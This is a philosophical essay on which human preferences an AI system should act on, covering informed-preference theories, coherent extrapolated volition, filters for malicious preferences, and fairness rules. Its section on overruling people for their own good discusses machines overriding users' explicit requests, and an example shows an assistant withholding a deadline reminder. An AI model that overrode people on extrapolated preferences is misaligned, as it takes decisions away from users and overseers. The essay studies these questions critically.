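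Shemmer thinks a version of this argument defeats the theory as philosophers usually state it, because nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article in which the philosopher Connie Rosati makes a similar argument, is less convinced. Rosati's example is someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity. She thinks an advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change so much from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own left to choose with. Norlin replies that this makes such an advisor hard to imagine but doesn't prove she is impossible. He also suggests an easier standard, on which a person is fully informed when she knows all she is capable of knowing.

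### Why listen to an informed self?

Even if the advisor is possible, a person may have no reason to listen to her. Rosati argues that what is good for someone has to connect with what she cares about. Take a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and so might want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what the advisor wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order it just because an imaginary version of her who loves it would.

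The philosopher Don Loeb, quoted by Fumagalli, makes the same complaint. He argues that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see why even the counterpart's wishes for that person should matter. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to work on another theorem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life better.

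Railton's question helps here because it lets the advisor set aside his own taste for theorems. It helps less with the friends, since the advisor who wants the woman to be kinder is already thinking about her life and not his own.

According to Shemmer, Rosati accepts that we can defer to an informed standpoint as long as it answers the concerns that led us to seek it. Ron went to a doctor because he wanted to recover, so he has good reason to care what he would choose if he understood antibiotics. But Rosati also warns that becoming fully informed could change someone's character for the worse.

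Rosati also thinks that full-information theories can't deal properly with people's ideals, because they identify a person with the motives she has now. Someone may want to be braver or kinder than those motives would make her. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are part of a person's motives, so an informed self would take them into account.

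### Hidden value judgements

Another objection is that "fully informed" sounds factual but depends on someone's view of what is good. The philosopher David Enoch compares correcting preferences to checking a watch's battery. We check the battery because there is a correct time, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show it. If it were four o'clock simply because the watch showed four, we would have no reason to check. Similarly, Enoch argues, if things are good for people simply because they want them, there is no reason to correct their wants before counting them. Correcting them makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good, and then that fact should be the target.

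Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the theory against this charge, fifteen years after attacking it on other grounds. He compares it to a test of which ice cream people like best. The tasters might rinse their mouths between flavours, vary the order and make sure that they are equally hungry each time, so that they respond to the ice cream and not to a trace of toothpaste. Nobody has to know in advance which flavour they ought to prefer, and the test's designer can even work blind. Information about what an option is really like likewise helps people respond to the option itself.

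This answer works for ice cream and for Ron's drugs, but it doesn't cover everything that Harsanyi wants to filter out. A man who keeps washing his hands may already know that they are clean, so more information won't stop him from wanting to wash them. To call his preference spurious, we have to decide which of his wishes are truly his own.

Shemmer finds a similar gap in Railton's version. John may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path only for his own benefit, and an advisor could likewise have selfish or even cruel wishes for the person he advises. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

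The difficulty is worse if the advisor's information includes the correct theory of what makes a life go well, because he could then apply that theory and his preferences would add nothing to the explanation. A designer might accept this circularity more easily than a philosopher, since a machine needs a usable estimate of what people want, not a definition of the good. But the designer still has to decide what the machine should correct in people's preferences and when it should stop correcting them.

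### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli gives up the ideal version, which he calls "extreme (and untenable)". He lists the criticisms by Sobel, Rosati and Loeb as objections to that version, and holds that they don't directly threaten the informed one. This seems right for many ordinary choices. We can find out that Ron would want drug A without anyone having to experience many different lives, and Ron would still be recognisably the same person after learning one more fact about pneumonia.

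He then addresses critics of the informed version, many of them economists. Robert Sugden and colleagues argue that it assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person, with consistent preferences that would emerge if the person stopped making mistakes. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent. If the agent is only hypothetical, they don't see why its preferences should matter.

Fumagalli replies that the theory does not need an inner agent. He cites a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which starts from people's choices under different conditions. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If Ana picks the brief summary over the mixed one wherever they appear on the menu, the brief summary counts as better for her. If she picks whichever comes first on the menu, the method does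 not determine which is better.

An exception applies when a choice is clearly a mistake. In Bernheim's later work, this means that the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen differently if she had understood them. Ana's choice of the brief summary might qualify, because she assumes that it covers everything important even though the lease notice is in the same pile of mail. The method doesn't require that she already had a complete ranking, since Bernheim thinks that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose.

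Critics also doubt that anyone can reconstruct informed preferences reliably. When two of a person's preferences conflict, there are usually several ways to resolve the conflict. For example, economists can't easily tell how much a person would save if he thought clearly, because it isn't obvious how much weight he should give the distant future.

Fumagalli accepts that this is a serious challenge but thinks that critics exaggerate it. Besides observing choices, researchers can ask factual questions to check whether someone has understood the options, or track her eyes to see whether she looked at all of them. Experiments have found that people whose preferences are circular often want to change them once they notice. An estimate can also be useful without being exact. If someone would pay $4 for a mug when a shop describes it one way and $6 when the shop describes it another way, we don't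 know exactly what the mug is worth to her, but we can say that $3 is a good price for her and $7 is not.

Bernheim concedes that his method may not distinguish much between options when nearly all of a person's choices are inconsistent. This is a limitation for an AI system, which would need to recognise such cases and avoid inventing a precise answer.

The remaining, more basic objection comes from philosophers such as Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman, who deny that something becomes good for a person just because she would want it with the right information. Fumagalli answers that the theory is plausible in most cases, and that the disputed cases are difficult for other theories too. One such case is an informed preference about something that seems unrelated to the person's own life, such as the fate of a stranger she will never hear about again.

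This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that health or friendship is good for people whether or not they want it. But the disagreement may matter less for building AI than for philosophy. Hausman accepts that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. An AI could therefore use informed preferences as evidence of what benefits people, even if its designers disagreed about what makes a life go well.

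### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for basing AI on idealised preferences comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

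Fred's volition is easy to work out here because he is wrong about only one fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligent machine to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might become any of several different people depending on how that education went.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong in such predictions. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, for example if there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

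The proposal is that a superintelligent AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, of humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. This goes well beyond correcting people's factual beliefs. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

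CEV also combines people's wishes differently from Harsanyi's sum. It acts where extrapolated wishes agree, and it gives more weight to wishes that are strong and settled. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity could cancel out a weak and muddled one among 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

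Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the idea and warns that it is meant for people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI with complicated targets.

Yudkowsky later described how the calculation might begin, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. In his example, a man is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. The AI builds a model of how the man makes decisions, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The corrected model predicts that he would want a glass of water. This works only if the AI can separate the man's values from his beliefs. Yudkowsky expects that to be hard, since an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy.

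Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine had some success with a much smaller version of the problem in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). Someone who steers a simulated spacecraft badly may be steering in a way that would work if the craft handled as he believes it does. Their method uses his actions to estimate his mistaken beliefs about the controls, and accounts for them when inferring his goal. They tested it in simulations and with 12 volunteers, and it identified people's intentions more accurately than methods that assume people understand the controls. But a game has fixed rules, so the researchers knew which of a player's beliefs were false.

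Sobel's objections apply to CEV too, since the AI has to extrapolate individual people. The essay on personal CEV argues that they are less serious there, because an AI only needs a good estimate of what someone values. It suggests simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament. No member has to live every life or lose any memories, and the vote settles disagreements between them. But each member knows only some of the possible lives, and members who become very wise may look down on the original person. If the simulations are detailed enough, they may also have moral claims of their own.

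Yudkowsky challenges one of Sobel's starting points. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give it to him. Living a life can therefore distort someone's judgement of it, and Yudkowsky would prefer an AI to judge possible futures by the values he has now. This works well for heroin but is less attractive for someone whose present values are narrow because she has never known anything else.

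### Overruling people for their own good

A machine that acts on what people would want if they were informed will sometimes refuse to do what they ask. Critics including Sugden, Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo object that relying on informed preferences leads experts to endorse paternalism they can't justify.

Defenders of the theory can answer that the aims still come from the person concerned. A doctor who forced painkillers on Freud because most patients want them would be acting against Freud's informed preference, so the theory doesn't justify it. Nor does it justify forcing an addict to stop if he has thought carefully and wants to continue. This is a good defence of the theory, but people can still misapply the theory, because whoever estimates what Freud would want can easily confuse it with what they would like him to want.

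Knowing what someone wants also doesn't settle how to help them. Yudkowsky lists several things a helpful person could do about Fred's boxes. The helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. The helper could also just hand over box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into the box Fred asked for, or let Fred make his own mistake and learn from it. Most of these would get Fred the diamond, but only some leave the decision to him. People usually care about whether they get to decide, and those preferences count too.

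Telling people the facts is often the simplest answer. If the assistant puts the lease notice at the top of Ana's brief summary, she can decide for herself whether she wants more detail, and nobody has to guess her informed preference. But an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day can't explain every one, and some explanations would take years of study to follow.

Yudkowsky thinks that people shouldn't act on a guess about what a friend wants unless the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a very powerful machine. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred angrily tells it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference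 between giving Fred that genie and shooting him.

This exception is hard to dismiss when granting a wish would be fatal. But it also allows people to be overruled by the most powerful machines, whose mistakes would do the most damage. The case for intervening is strongest when the danger is clear and the person could easily understand it if he listened, and much weaker when a machine has extrapolated someone's preferences so far that he can't follow its reasons.

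### Harmful aims that survive information

Gabriel agrees that informed preferences avoid many errors and come closer to what people really want, but he has two objections to making them the target for AI. First, a machine has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes to find the informed ones, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. Second, informed people may still have harmful aims. David Hume held that a person can be fully informed and reason well about how to get what he wants, while wanting anything at all, including harm to himself or others.

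Some philosophers respond with a stricter idea of rationality that also requires worthwhile aims. They would call it irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass at the expense of health and friendship, however well informed the choice is. Gabriel avoids this idea because philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to aims at all and, if it does, which aims it requires.

In *The alignment problem's problem*, Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) reply that Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly. They propose aligning AI with the preferences of idealised observers, which they argue researchers can approximate empirically. Their *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* develops such a method for deciding who should receive a donated kidney. The AI learns how people make these judgements, then predicts what they would decide without ignorance, confusion or bias.

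Suppose a member of a hospital committee believes that a patient's race should make no difference, but her decisions consistently favour patients of her own race. A model of her judgements could detect this bias and show what she would decide without it. It could also account for medical facts she had forgotten. These corrections would help her apply standards she already holds.

This partly answers Gabriel's first objection. The method still involves a filter, but it starts from judgements that people have actually made, and they can inspect each correction and object to it. Testing the final result is harder. Software can learn to read lung scans better than radiologists because later tests show which patients had cancer, but no later test shows what the committee member would have thought under ideal conditions. Asking her whether she agrees with the AI's answer is not a reliable check,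 because the answer can influence her. In an experiment by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, described in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, participants favoured patients with a higher life expectancy after a fake AI told them that they would care more about life expectancy.

Gabriel's objection about harmful aims is harder to answer this way. The correction for race works because the committee member thinks race shouldn't matter. If she thought it should, correcting her by her own standards would leave the favouritism in place. Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred has the same weakness, since it relies on Fred disapproving of his own hatred. Harsanyi did not expect information to solve this problem, and he excluded malicious preferences separately, on moral grounds.

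## The case for counting only ethical preferences

Suppose Chloe is about to miss a contract deadline and the office assistant could remind her. The reminder is worth 6 points of utility to her. Ben dislikes her and would get 4 points from watching her fail, and a colleague in another department who feels the same way would get 3. An assistant that adds up preferences stays silent, because the two colleagues' total of 7 is more than Chloe's 6. Nobody is misinformed, so counting only informed preferences wouldn't change the result.

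In a much darker case, which Chang recounts in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that the mere presence of a small minority upset them. If enough people felt this way, removing the minority would raise the total. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasy, since no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews strongly enough to outweigh what Jews suffered. Chang answers, as Harsanyi did, that weak desires are enough if there are many of them. If each onlooker got only 0.1 points from Chloe's failure, 61 onlookers would outweigh her. Giving malice a tenth of its normal weight would only raise the number to 601, so Chang thinks it has to be left out altogether. An AI system with millions of users could have that many onlookers in either case.

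A designer could make the count more ethical in two ways, which people often confuse. The first is to remove bad preferences and add up the rest. The second is to set aside what people want for themselves and ask only what they would choose as impartial judges.

### Leaving malice out of the total

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, however well informed the person is. He thinks our duty to help other people get what they want comes from general goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Ben can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Chloe. Ben still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count in its decisions. His other preferences, such as his wish for a quiet office, count as much as anyone's.

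The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls this "laundering" preferences, and distinguishes two kinds of filter. An output filter blocks certain decisions regardless of the total, as a legal right does. An input filter removes certain preferences before anyone adds them up. Goodin favours input filters because counting a wish to humiliate someone disrespects her, even if she comes to no harm. Input filters also cover more cases. Chloe probably has no right to a reminder about her deadline, so a rule that only protected rights would let the assistant stay silent.

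Goodin also tries to justify laundering preferences by appealing to people's own preferences. This is easy if Ben, like Yudkowsky's Fred, disapproves of his own hatred. Goodin argues that even a sadist who is happy as he is has a stake in society recognising people's dignity, because only that recognition makes humiliating a person more satisfying than kicking a dog. But a sadist could want society to respect everyone except his own victims.

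### Asking people to judge impartially

According to Harsanyi, each of us has two sets of preferences. Our personal preferences guide everyday life and give extra weight to ourselves, our families and our friends. Our moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, and we form them perhaps only in the rare moments when we force ourselves to be impartial. An AI system that counted only ethical preferences in the strict sense would use these moral preferences.

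In Harsanyi's theorem, the overall ranking is one impartial person's moral preference, built from everybody's personal preferences. He did not propose polling people's moral preferences instead of their personal ones. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each wanted only the impartially best outcome, none of them would have any interests for the others to be impartial about. A machine would still have to find out what each person wants for themselves.

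A poll of impartial judgements could still help a machine compare one person's gains with another's. Harsanyi expects impartial people to agree, in theory, as long as they agree about the facts and about these comparisons. The machine could get them from people who are trying to be impartial, which would at least give it a principle for choosing whose comparisons to trust.

People are poor judges of their own impartiality. Someone who wants the whole country to follow his religion's rules about sex may sincerely believe that he is thinking of everyone. By Harsanyi's definition, he is impartial only if he has given equal weight to the interests of the people who would have to obey. Goodin is more hopeful, because he thinks people filter their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. In Thai village meetings, for example, villagers often voted on public works differently from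 how they had said they would, and concern for the community grew during the discussion. People who rate an AI's answers usually do so alone, so they don't have to defend their preferences to anyone.

### External preferences and the swimming pool

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude many more preferences than Harsanyi did, ruling out every external preference, whether kind or cruel. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he reasoned that everyone has a right to equal consideration when society shares out goods and opportunities, and that counting external preferences counts some people twice.

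Suppose twelve neighbours can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Three would use neither but favour the pool because they approve of athletes.

| | Pool | Theatre |
|---|---|---|
| People who would use it | 4 | 5 |
| People who would use neither | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

Counting the three admirers of athletes in effect gives the four swimmers seven votes, so the pool wins by 7 to 5. Without the admirers, the theatre wins by 5 to 4. Dworkin objects that the theatre-goers lose because their neighbours think more highly of swimmers than of them.

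H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that each of the three admirers has one vote, like everybody else, so ignoring it means counting them less than once. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

Dworkin's underlying argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians start from the principle that everyone's preferences count equally, so they must regard the Nazi's theory as false, and Dworkin thinks they can't consistently help carry it out. Chang doubts that this is a strict contradiction, since someone can reject a view and still give weight to the people who hold it. But it would be odd to do so, because a utilitarian who counted political preferences would have to work like a pollster, and would sometimes sacrifice people's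 own interests to a popular theory he thought was wrong.

This is convincing about the Nazi and less so about the pool. The three neighbours may think that sport is good for a town without believing that swimmers matter more than theatre-goers. Dworkin's filter also lets through some preferences that most people would find objectionable. In one of his examples, a white applicant favours a whites-only law school. His preference is external, and so doesn't count, if it comes from contempt for black people, but it is personal, and so counts, if he just wants less competition for a place.

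### Counting the same welfare more than once

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gives a more exact version of the double-counting argument. Suppose that a medical treatment would be worth 10 points to Chloe or 30 to a stranger who has no friends. Chloe has five friends, and each cares half as much about her welfare as about their own. If we count their concern, treating her is worth

10 + 5 × (0.5 × 10) = 35,

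so she gets the treatment, although the stranger needs it three times as badly. Her recovery has gone into the total once for her and again for each friend.

Ng would leave this concern out but keep any happiness that comes with it. If Chloe's friends feel happier when she recovers, that benefits them as well as her. But if they would want her to recover even if they never heard about it, counting that preference only counts her welfare again. Ng takes this as a reason to add up happiness instead of preferences. That rule wouldn't by itself protect Chloe from Ben, though, because it would also count his pleasure at her failure.

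Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, draws a similar line, but to work out what benefits a single person. Suppose you and a friend both want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you would make the same choice again. If people benefit by getting what they most prefer, giving up the slice was best for you, which seems wrong because you made a sacrifice.

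Some philosophers respond by counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, because a football fan gains something when her team wins. He would count only desires for things that genuinely attract us, not those that merely dispose us to act. On this test the fan's desire counts, while a dutiful wish to give away the pizza may not. The test would be hard for a machine that learns from behaviour to apply, since people act on both kinds of desire.

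### When everyone wants to meddle

External preferences also conflict with the idea that people should control their own private lives. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort at having to read it even more.

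| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose we give each man just one protected choice, between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The lewd man would rather read it, so "lewd man reads" must rank above "nobody reads". The prude would rather not, so "nobody reads" must rank above "prude reads". But both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd man reads", so a rule that respects unanimity must rank "prude reads" higher. The ranking is therefore circular and has no best option.

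The example proves that no rule can accept every combination of preferences, respect unanimous ones, give at least two people a protected choice of this kind, and always avoid such circles. The conflict can arise without spite. Suppose Ana and Ben each dislike injections, but each cares more about the other having a flu jab than about avoiding their own. If both decide for themselves, neither has one, although both would have preferred that both did.

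Sen's case is a problem for Dworkin's filter. If only personal preferences count, the best outcome is that the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both men would rather the prude read it and the lewd man didn't. The filter can therefore make a machine act against everyone's wishes, which is Harsanyi's supporters' objection to maximin. A designer could require the machine to respect unanimity only among the preferences that pass the filter. That would remove the conflict, but Harsanyi's theorem would then no longer guarantee that the machine will do what everyone actually prefers.

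The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested letting people give up their rights by agreement. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to. Sen replied that nobody could be sure the prude had read it, and that under Gibbard's system personal rights give way whenever they conflict with a unanimous preference. Chang sides with Gibbard. If both men care more about each other's reading than about their own, forbidding their bargain only stops them from acting on their own priorities. This suggests a sensible compromise in which an AI system would carry out an arrangement both people had freely accepted, but would not restrict one person merely because another disapproved.

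### Is the filter circular?

Harsanyi set out to build morality from people's preferences, and then used a moral standard to decide which preferences count. His appeal to goodwill answers the charge of circularity, because goodwill is his reason for caring about other people's preferences, not a result of his theory. He admits that reason alone can't give anyone this commitment. He claims to prove only that people who already want to serve everyone's interests must follow his rule if they do so rationally.

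The answer means Harsanyi can't claim to have built morality from preferences alone. It also leaves open whether goodwill requires the filter. Someone who wished both Ben and Chloe well might be glad of Ben's pleasure but much sorrier about Chloe's loss. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart similarly thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism disgusts us because sadists nearly always do harm.

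The filter also conflicts with one of Harsanyi's arguments for equal weights. Someone who had an equal chance of being anyone in the office might turn out to be Ben, with his spite, and would then enjoy watching Chloe fail. Her expected utility includes that enjoyment, so she has no reason to ignore it. Chang accepts that the filter doesn't fit this argument and instead bases the filter on an ideal observer with equal concern for everyone. Harsanyi's shorter argument for equal weights still holds, because everyone's preferences go through the same filter.

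### What a wide filter would delete

A filter that removes all external preferences removes generous preferences along with malicious ones. Suppose that two of the five theatre-goers would rather let the swimmers have their pool. If we ignore the admirers of athletes, six people now support the pool and three support the theatre. But Dworkin's filter counts only what the two generous theatre-goers want for themselves, which is the theatre, so the theatre wins by 5 to 4.

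Dworkin would also exclude preferences based on a sense of justice. His argument about the Nazi applies to anyone whose political theory isn't utilitarian, including followers of John Rawls. He would even exclude a personal choice that rests on a moral view, such as living simply so that other people can have more. Chang points out that if environmentalists enjoy recycling because they believe in it, a planner who followed Dworkin strictly would ignore their satisfaction and try to get them to recycle less.

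Harsanyi's original filter avoids this by counting altruistic preferences, but it also counts favouritism. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed and more pleased when white people do. He has no malice towards anyone, but if many people share his feelings, the total will favour white applicants for every job. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded, including altruistic ones.

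Chang proposes counting people's moral views when those views shape their own lives, but not when people would impose them on others. The environmentalists' enjoyment of recycling would count, and so would a person's wish to avoid seeing pornography in the street, but not a wish to stop others from looking at it in private. This seems the best available distinction, though it still gives no weight to the two neighbours who wanted the swimmers to have their pool. A machine could partly account for their generosity by letting them transfer their claim to the swimmers, much as Gibbard lets people give up their rights.

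### Who decides what counts as malice?

Gabriel raises the same problem for AI. People have preferences about other people's sexuality and private behaviour, and a system that counted these preferences automatically could restrict the freedom of the people they concern. He also mentions malicious preferences, such as wanting to see another person fail painfully. But a system can leave out such preferences only if someone can recognise them.

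Harsanyi knew he had no precise test. He credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, but complained that Nelson had offered no clear criterion. Harsanyi's own list of bad motives doesn't provide one either. If Ben objects to Chloe's bonus, he may be envious, or he may have noticed that their manager shares out bonuses unfairly. A woman who wants her robber sent to prison may feel both resentment and a sense of justice, and be unable to say how much of each.

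In *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) makes a similar objection to Harsanyi's filter for mistaken preferences. An impartial observer is supposed to imagine being Paul, with Paul's tastes. But if some of Paul's preferences don't count, the observer can only use their own standards to decide which Paul to imagine. Heath feared that this would end in compulsory insurance and compulsory visits to the dentist. A filter for malice is less threatening because it doesn't make anyone do things for their own good, but it could still silence people. A government that controlled the filter might classify poor people's complaints about the rich as envy and stop counting them. Giving the decision to a public procedure instead of the developer or a ministry would reduce this risk but not remove it.

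The evidence that machines learn from makes the problem worse, because a vote or a rating doesn't show the motive behind it. Dworkin noticed that nobody can separate the personal and external parts of a vote, so he proposed that the law protect freedoms such as speech and the choice of sexual partner, where external preferences are especially likely to decide the result. AI developers could similarly forbid certain actions outright. They wouldn't need to know anyone's motives, but the bans would still miss small cruelties like the assistant's silence about Chloe's deadline.

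Stuart Russell takes up malice and envy in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He treats a person's overall happiness as her own well-being plus some multiple of another person's. The multiple is positive if she cares about the other person and negative if she wants him to suffer. Russell follows Harsanyi on the negative case and thinks it reasonable for designers to make machines ignore it. Envy is different because it depends on the gap between two people. Suppose that Ben gives Chloe's well-being a weight of 0.1 out of kindness, but loses 0.3 for every point by which she is better off than he is. His happiness is then

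Ben's well-being + 0.1 × Chloe's − 0.3 × (Chloe's − Ben's),

which comes to 1.3 times his own well-being minus 0.2 times hers. His envy has the same effect as a mild wish to harm her, even though he is fond of her. Pride in being ahead works in the same way.

Few people are sadists, but most of us feel some envy and pride. A machine that ignored both would have to discount part of the pleasure people take in winning a prize, getting a promotion or owning a better car than the neighbours. It would also have to work out which part, because Ben may like his new car partly because it drives well and partly because Chloe's is older.

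## The case for fairness in who gets what they prefer

Filtering out mistaken and malicious preferences changes which preferences are counted, but not how they are added up. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe were all well informed and wanted only good things for one another, maximizing the total could still leave Chloe with nothing. Some critics therefore object to the adding itself and think an AI system should consider who gains and who loses.

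### What a total leaves out

It is sensible to accept pain at the dentist in return for comfort later, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls argues that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own and chooses for them all as he would for himself. But when Chloe goes without a useful summary so that Ana and Ben can have the one they like, nobody experiences both the loss and the gain. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

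Utilitarians can use equality to break ties, and would then prefer utilities of 7, 7 and 6 to utilities of 10, 10 and 0. The tie-break is weak, though, because utilities of 10, 10 and 0.1 have a larger total and would be preferred to the fairer option. Utilitarians can also answer that sacrificing a few people for the many rarely produces the largest total in practice, so a society seeking that total should firmly protect everyone's liberty. Rawls accepts that this may be true, but objects that the argument makes people's liberties depend on uncertain forecasts and reduces our conviction that such sacrifices are unjust to "a socially useful illusion".

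Rawls also appeals to Kant's principle that we should never treat a person merely as a means. He thinks we break it if we put someone's interests second because others would gain more. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, finds this reading forced. He argues that using Chloe as a means would involve using her body or abilities for other people's benefit without proper concern for her, but here she only goes without something she had no prior right to. And if that did count as using her, then denying Ana and Ben something important for the sake of a small benefit to Chloe would count as using them. Harsanyi seems right about Kant, but Rawls' complaint about separate persons doesn't depend on Kant, since Ana's and Ben's gains do nothing to make up for Chloe's loss.

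### Four ways to combine the same numbers

If the utilities of *n* people are u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, a machine could score each option in any of these ways and pick the one with the highest score:

- Sum: u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ
- Maximin: the smallest of u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ
- Prioritarian rule with square roots: √u₁ + √u₂ + ... + √uₙ
- Nash product: u₁ × u₂ × ... × uₙ

The mathematician John Nash introduced the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. In his version, each number represents how much a person gains compared with having no deal.

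Suppose that the office assistant can divide its effort between its three users according to policy A, B or C.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Minimum | Sum of square roots | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 3.16 + 3.16 + 1 = 7.32 | 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3 × 2.236 = 6.71 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 + 2.83 + 1.73 = 7.56 | 9 × 8 × 3 = 216 |

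A is best under the sum, B under maximin, and C under the other two rules. Moving from A to C takes three points from Ana and Ben combined and gives Chloe only two, so the total falls. But the sum of the square roots rises, because Ana's and Ben's fall by about 0.5 altogether while Chloe's rises by about 0.7. The Nash product depends on proportional changes. Ana loses a tenth of her utility and Ben a fifth, while Chloe's triples, so the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16 times as large.

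Maximin uses only the lowest number, so it ranks (5, 5, 5) and (5, 9, 9) equally. Rawls favours a refinement that economists call leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

The rules also need different information. Doubling all of Chloe's numbers would again change which option the sum picks, this time from A to C, but it would double all three Nash products and leave their order unchanged. The Nash product therefore doesn't need a common unit for comparing people's gains, though both it and the square-root rule need a zero point for each person.

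The choice of zero matters in practice because it raises the question of whether an AI system should be fair in what it provides or try to make people's lives as a whole go fairly. Suppose all three colleagues already have 20 points from the rest of their lives. Policy A then brings their totals to 30, 30 and 21, and it becomes the better choice under both the square-root rule and the Nash product. If only Chloe has the extra 20 points, the totals under policy A are 10, 10 and 21, and it is the better choice even under maximin. A system that has data only on how useful people find its answers can't distinguish between these situations.

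Nozick's utility monster shows how much the rules differ. Suppose the assistant has 11 spare hours to divide between Ana and Ben, and each hour is worth 1 point to Ana and 10 points to Ben.

| Rule | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 11 | 0 | 110 |
| Square roots | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Nash product | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Maximin | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

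The square-root rule barely limits the utility monster's share of the time. Maximin creates the opposite problem by giving most of the time to the person who benefits least from it.

### Tossing a coin

Unfairness can also lie in people's chances. The economist Peter Diamond showed this in 1967 with a case against Harsanyi's theorem, the proof that rational and unanimous choice leads to a weighted sum. Suppose the assistant has time either for Ana's slides or for Chloe's contract, and each job is worth 10 points to the person who wants it. With equal weights, doing the slides scores 10, checking the contract scores 10, and tossing a coin to decide scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. Under Harsanyi's formula, the assistant has no reason to toss the coin instead of choosing Ana. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Chloe a fair chance.

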